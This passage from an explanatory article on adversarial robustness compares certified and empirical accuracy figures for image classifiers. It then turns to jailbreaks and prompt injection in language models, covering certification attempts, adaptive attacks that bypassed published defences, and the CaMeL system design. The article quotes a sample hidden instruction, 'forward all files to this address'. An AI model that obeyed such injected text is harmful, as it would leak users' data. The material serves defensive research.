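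The table gives leading deterministic results for each norm. The ReLU figures are averages over six training runs. Each ReLU network has seven layers, and the CIFAR-10 version has about 17 million parameters. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are reduced versions of ImageNet.

| Network | Images | Norm and radius | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
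| ReLU with teacher | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 17 million | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| ReLU with teacher | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17 million | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | – | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| ReLU with teacher | TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 7 layers | 43.9% | 27.6% |
| ReLU with teacher | ImageNet64 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 7 layers | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
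| LipNeXt, generated images | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| LipNeXt | TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

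Nobody should read the 81.7% as better than the 40.4%, because the two certificates use different norms.

Size explains only part of LipNeXt's success. On CIFAR-10, training on generated images raised the 256-million-parameter version's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and doubling the network's size then added 2.5 points. Without generated images, a larger network did worse at the larger radii. On ImageNet, an earlier network, BRONet, reached 40.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 with 86 million parameters and generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% with about 23 times as many parameters and no generated images.

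At the larger ImageNet radius of 1, enlarging the network helped more. In a test on 400 of the 1,000 categories, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign yet of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping after about 64.

Randomized smoothing does much better at that radius. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an existing image generator to remove the noise from each copy, then passed the result to an existing classifier. They certified about 54% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 without training either network for the task. But their certificates hold only with high probability, and each one takes thousands of runs of two large networks, whereas LipNeXt needs only one run.

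More data will probably continue to help, with each gain requiring more data than the last. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. They doubt this trend can continue indefinitely.

They also warn that some certificates have been wrong. A common method for calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. In one demonstration, a network received robustness certificates for 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, even though most of the images had adversarial examples within that distance. LipNeXt trains faster by using 16-bit numbers, but Brau's team point out that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

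### What the gap between the two records means

The 42% and 74% figures come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure how many images are robust but not proven to be. De Palma's comparison of teacher and student networks gives both bounds for each network. Its certified accuracy figures cover only the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of computation per image.

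| CIFAR-10 network | ℓ∞ radius | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, adversarial training | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student, certified training | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, adversarial training | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student, certified training | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy must be close to 36%, and neither a better verifier nor a better attack could change its score much. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost 0% to 41.6%. It is probably near the top of that range, since years of stronger attacks have lowered the scores of adversarially trained networks by only a few points. But that is a judgement from experience, so the teacher is no use to a buyer who wants a proof.

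Certified training therefore makes the network easier to verify but apparently less robust. Known attacks succeed against the student on 63% of images, compared with 58% for the teacher and 26% for the record network of 2024. The comparison with the 2024 network is not entirely fair, because that network was much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. It is an open question whether a network could be as resistant to attacks as the 2024 network and also be proved to be so. No verifier has come close to demonstrating this, although no theorem rules it out.

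### Language models have no agreed perturbation set

Researchers at least agree on what to measure for photographs, but they have no such agreement for two kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its designers meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else.

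An attacker can rephrase a request in countless ways, translate it or spread it over several messages. No measure of distance between texts captures which versions count as the same request. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Companies often add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads the messages and blocks dangerous ones, but the same attacker can try to fool it too.

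Some text classifiers do have certificates. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a simple one for harmful requests, which works like the inverse ball described earlier. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 words to the end of a request to disguise it. The defender checks 21 versions of the message, removing from 0 to 20 words from the end, and blocks the message if the classifier flags any of them. One version must be the original request, so the defence blocks every disguised request whose original the classifier would have flagged. The drawback is that a harmless message now has 21 chances to cause a false alarm.

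If the attacker can insert words anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly, to more than 160,000 for a 100-word message with up to three inserted words. The certificate also gives no protection against rephrasing, because no version of a rephrased message is the original.

In 2025 Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended Lipschitz certificates to edit distance. Their network sorts news articles into four topics and certifies each one in a single run. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% against one edit and 13.9% against two. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can rewrite a whole message. The network uses convolutions, whereas modern language models are transformers. Researchers have designed replacements for the attention layer that do have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau's team know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

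Without certificates, developers rely on testing, and most published defences have failed adaptive testing. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported bypassing 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had claimed that almost no attacks succeeded. Some safety classifiers have resisted attacks better. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a single method that worked on all the test questions. A participant in a later public test of an improved version did find one.

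### Guarantees in the surrounding system

Another approach is to assume that the attacker can fool the model and try to limit the consequences. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, does this for assistants that read untrusted text and take actions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email meeting notes to the address in Bob's last message.

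1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find Bob's message, extract the address, attach the notes and send them.
2. A second language model reads Bob's message and returns the address. It cannot take any actions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks rules written in advance, such as "notes may go only to people who attended". If an action breaks a rule, it stops or asks the user.

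The model that writes the program never reads Bob's message, so an instruction hidden in the message, such as "forward all files to this address", cannot add a step to the program. This holds for any instruction, however carefully the attacker words it. The guarantee doesn't require defining a perturbation set or proving anything about a neural network.

However, CaMeL guarantees less than a certificate for a classifier would. The hidden text can still make the second model return the wrong address, and then only the rules can block the attack. If the user had asked for a summary of the message, the attacker could make the summary false. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does nothing about jailbreaks. On a standard set of assistant tasks, it completed 77% with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. In the same year,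 Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed a similar system that tracks the source of all the information an assistant uses.

### Who expects what

Some researchers still expect larger networks and better training to bring security. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 forecast is the best-known example. In January 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that giving a language model more time to reason, without adversarial training, made many attacks less successful and often pushed their success rate towards zero, though with important exceptions. In January 2026 Hu's team concluded that Lipschitz certificates can benefit from the same growth in scale as the rest of the field.

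Their strongest evidence is the certified ℓ2 record, because no future attack can reverse a sound certificate. It rose from 58.4% to 81.7% in five years, which is real progress, though at a very small radius. The empirical record is weaker support, since the team that holds it concluded in 2024 that scale would not be enough and called for better algorithms and network designs. The results on reasoning time apply to the attacks OpenAI tried, and the history of defences gives little reason to assume new attacks will behave the same way.

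Other researchers think a decade of work has achieved little. In a February 2025 position paper, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that progress had been slow even on toy problems such as small changes to images. They said language models pose problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, so another decade might also bring little progress. The CIFAR-10 record supports them if the aim is security. Under attack, the best network fails on 26% of test images, and the worst-case loss on each of those images is at least 0.69. Its average worst-case loss over the test set is therefore at least 0.18, whereas the 2017 proposal asked for a value close to zero. They give less weight to certificates, where progress has been steadier and evaluation errors are easier to rule out.

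Carlini and Tramèr also helped design CaMeL, which tries to secure the system instead of the network. In June 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that general-purpose assistants built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommended designs in which an assistant that has read untrusted text can no longer trigger any action with serious consequences. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should limit the damage it can do.

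CaMeL is the best evidence for this view, because its guarantee covers every possible wording of an attack while reducing completed tasks by only about seven percentage points. The approach works when a system can separate what the model reads from what the system does. It helps much less when the label itself is the decision. A spam filter has to decide whether a message is spam, and no rule about where the message came from can replace that judgement. Adding a PIN to a door lock with face recognition makes the door safer, but the classifier remains as easy to fool as before.
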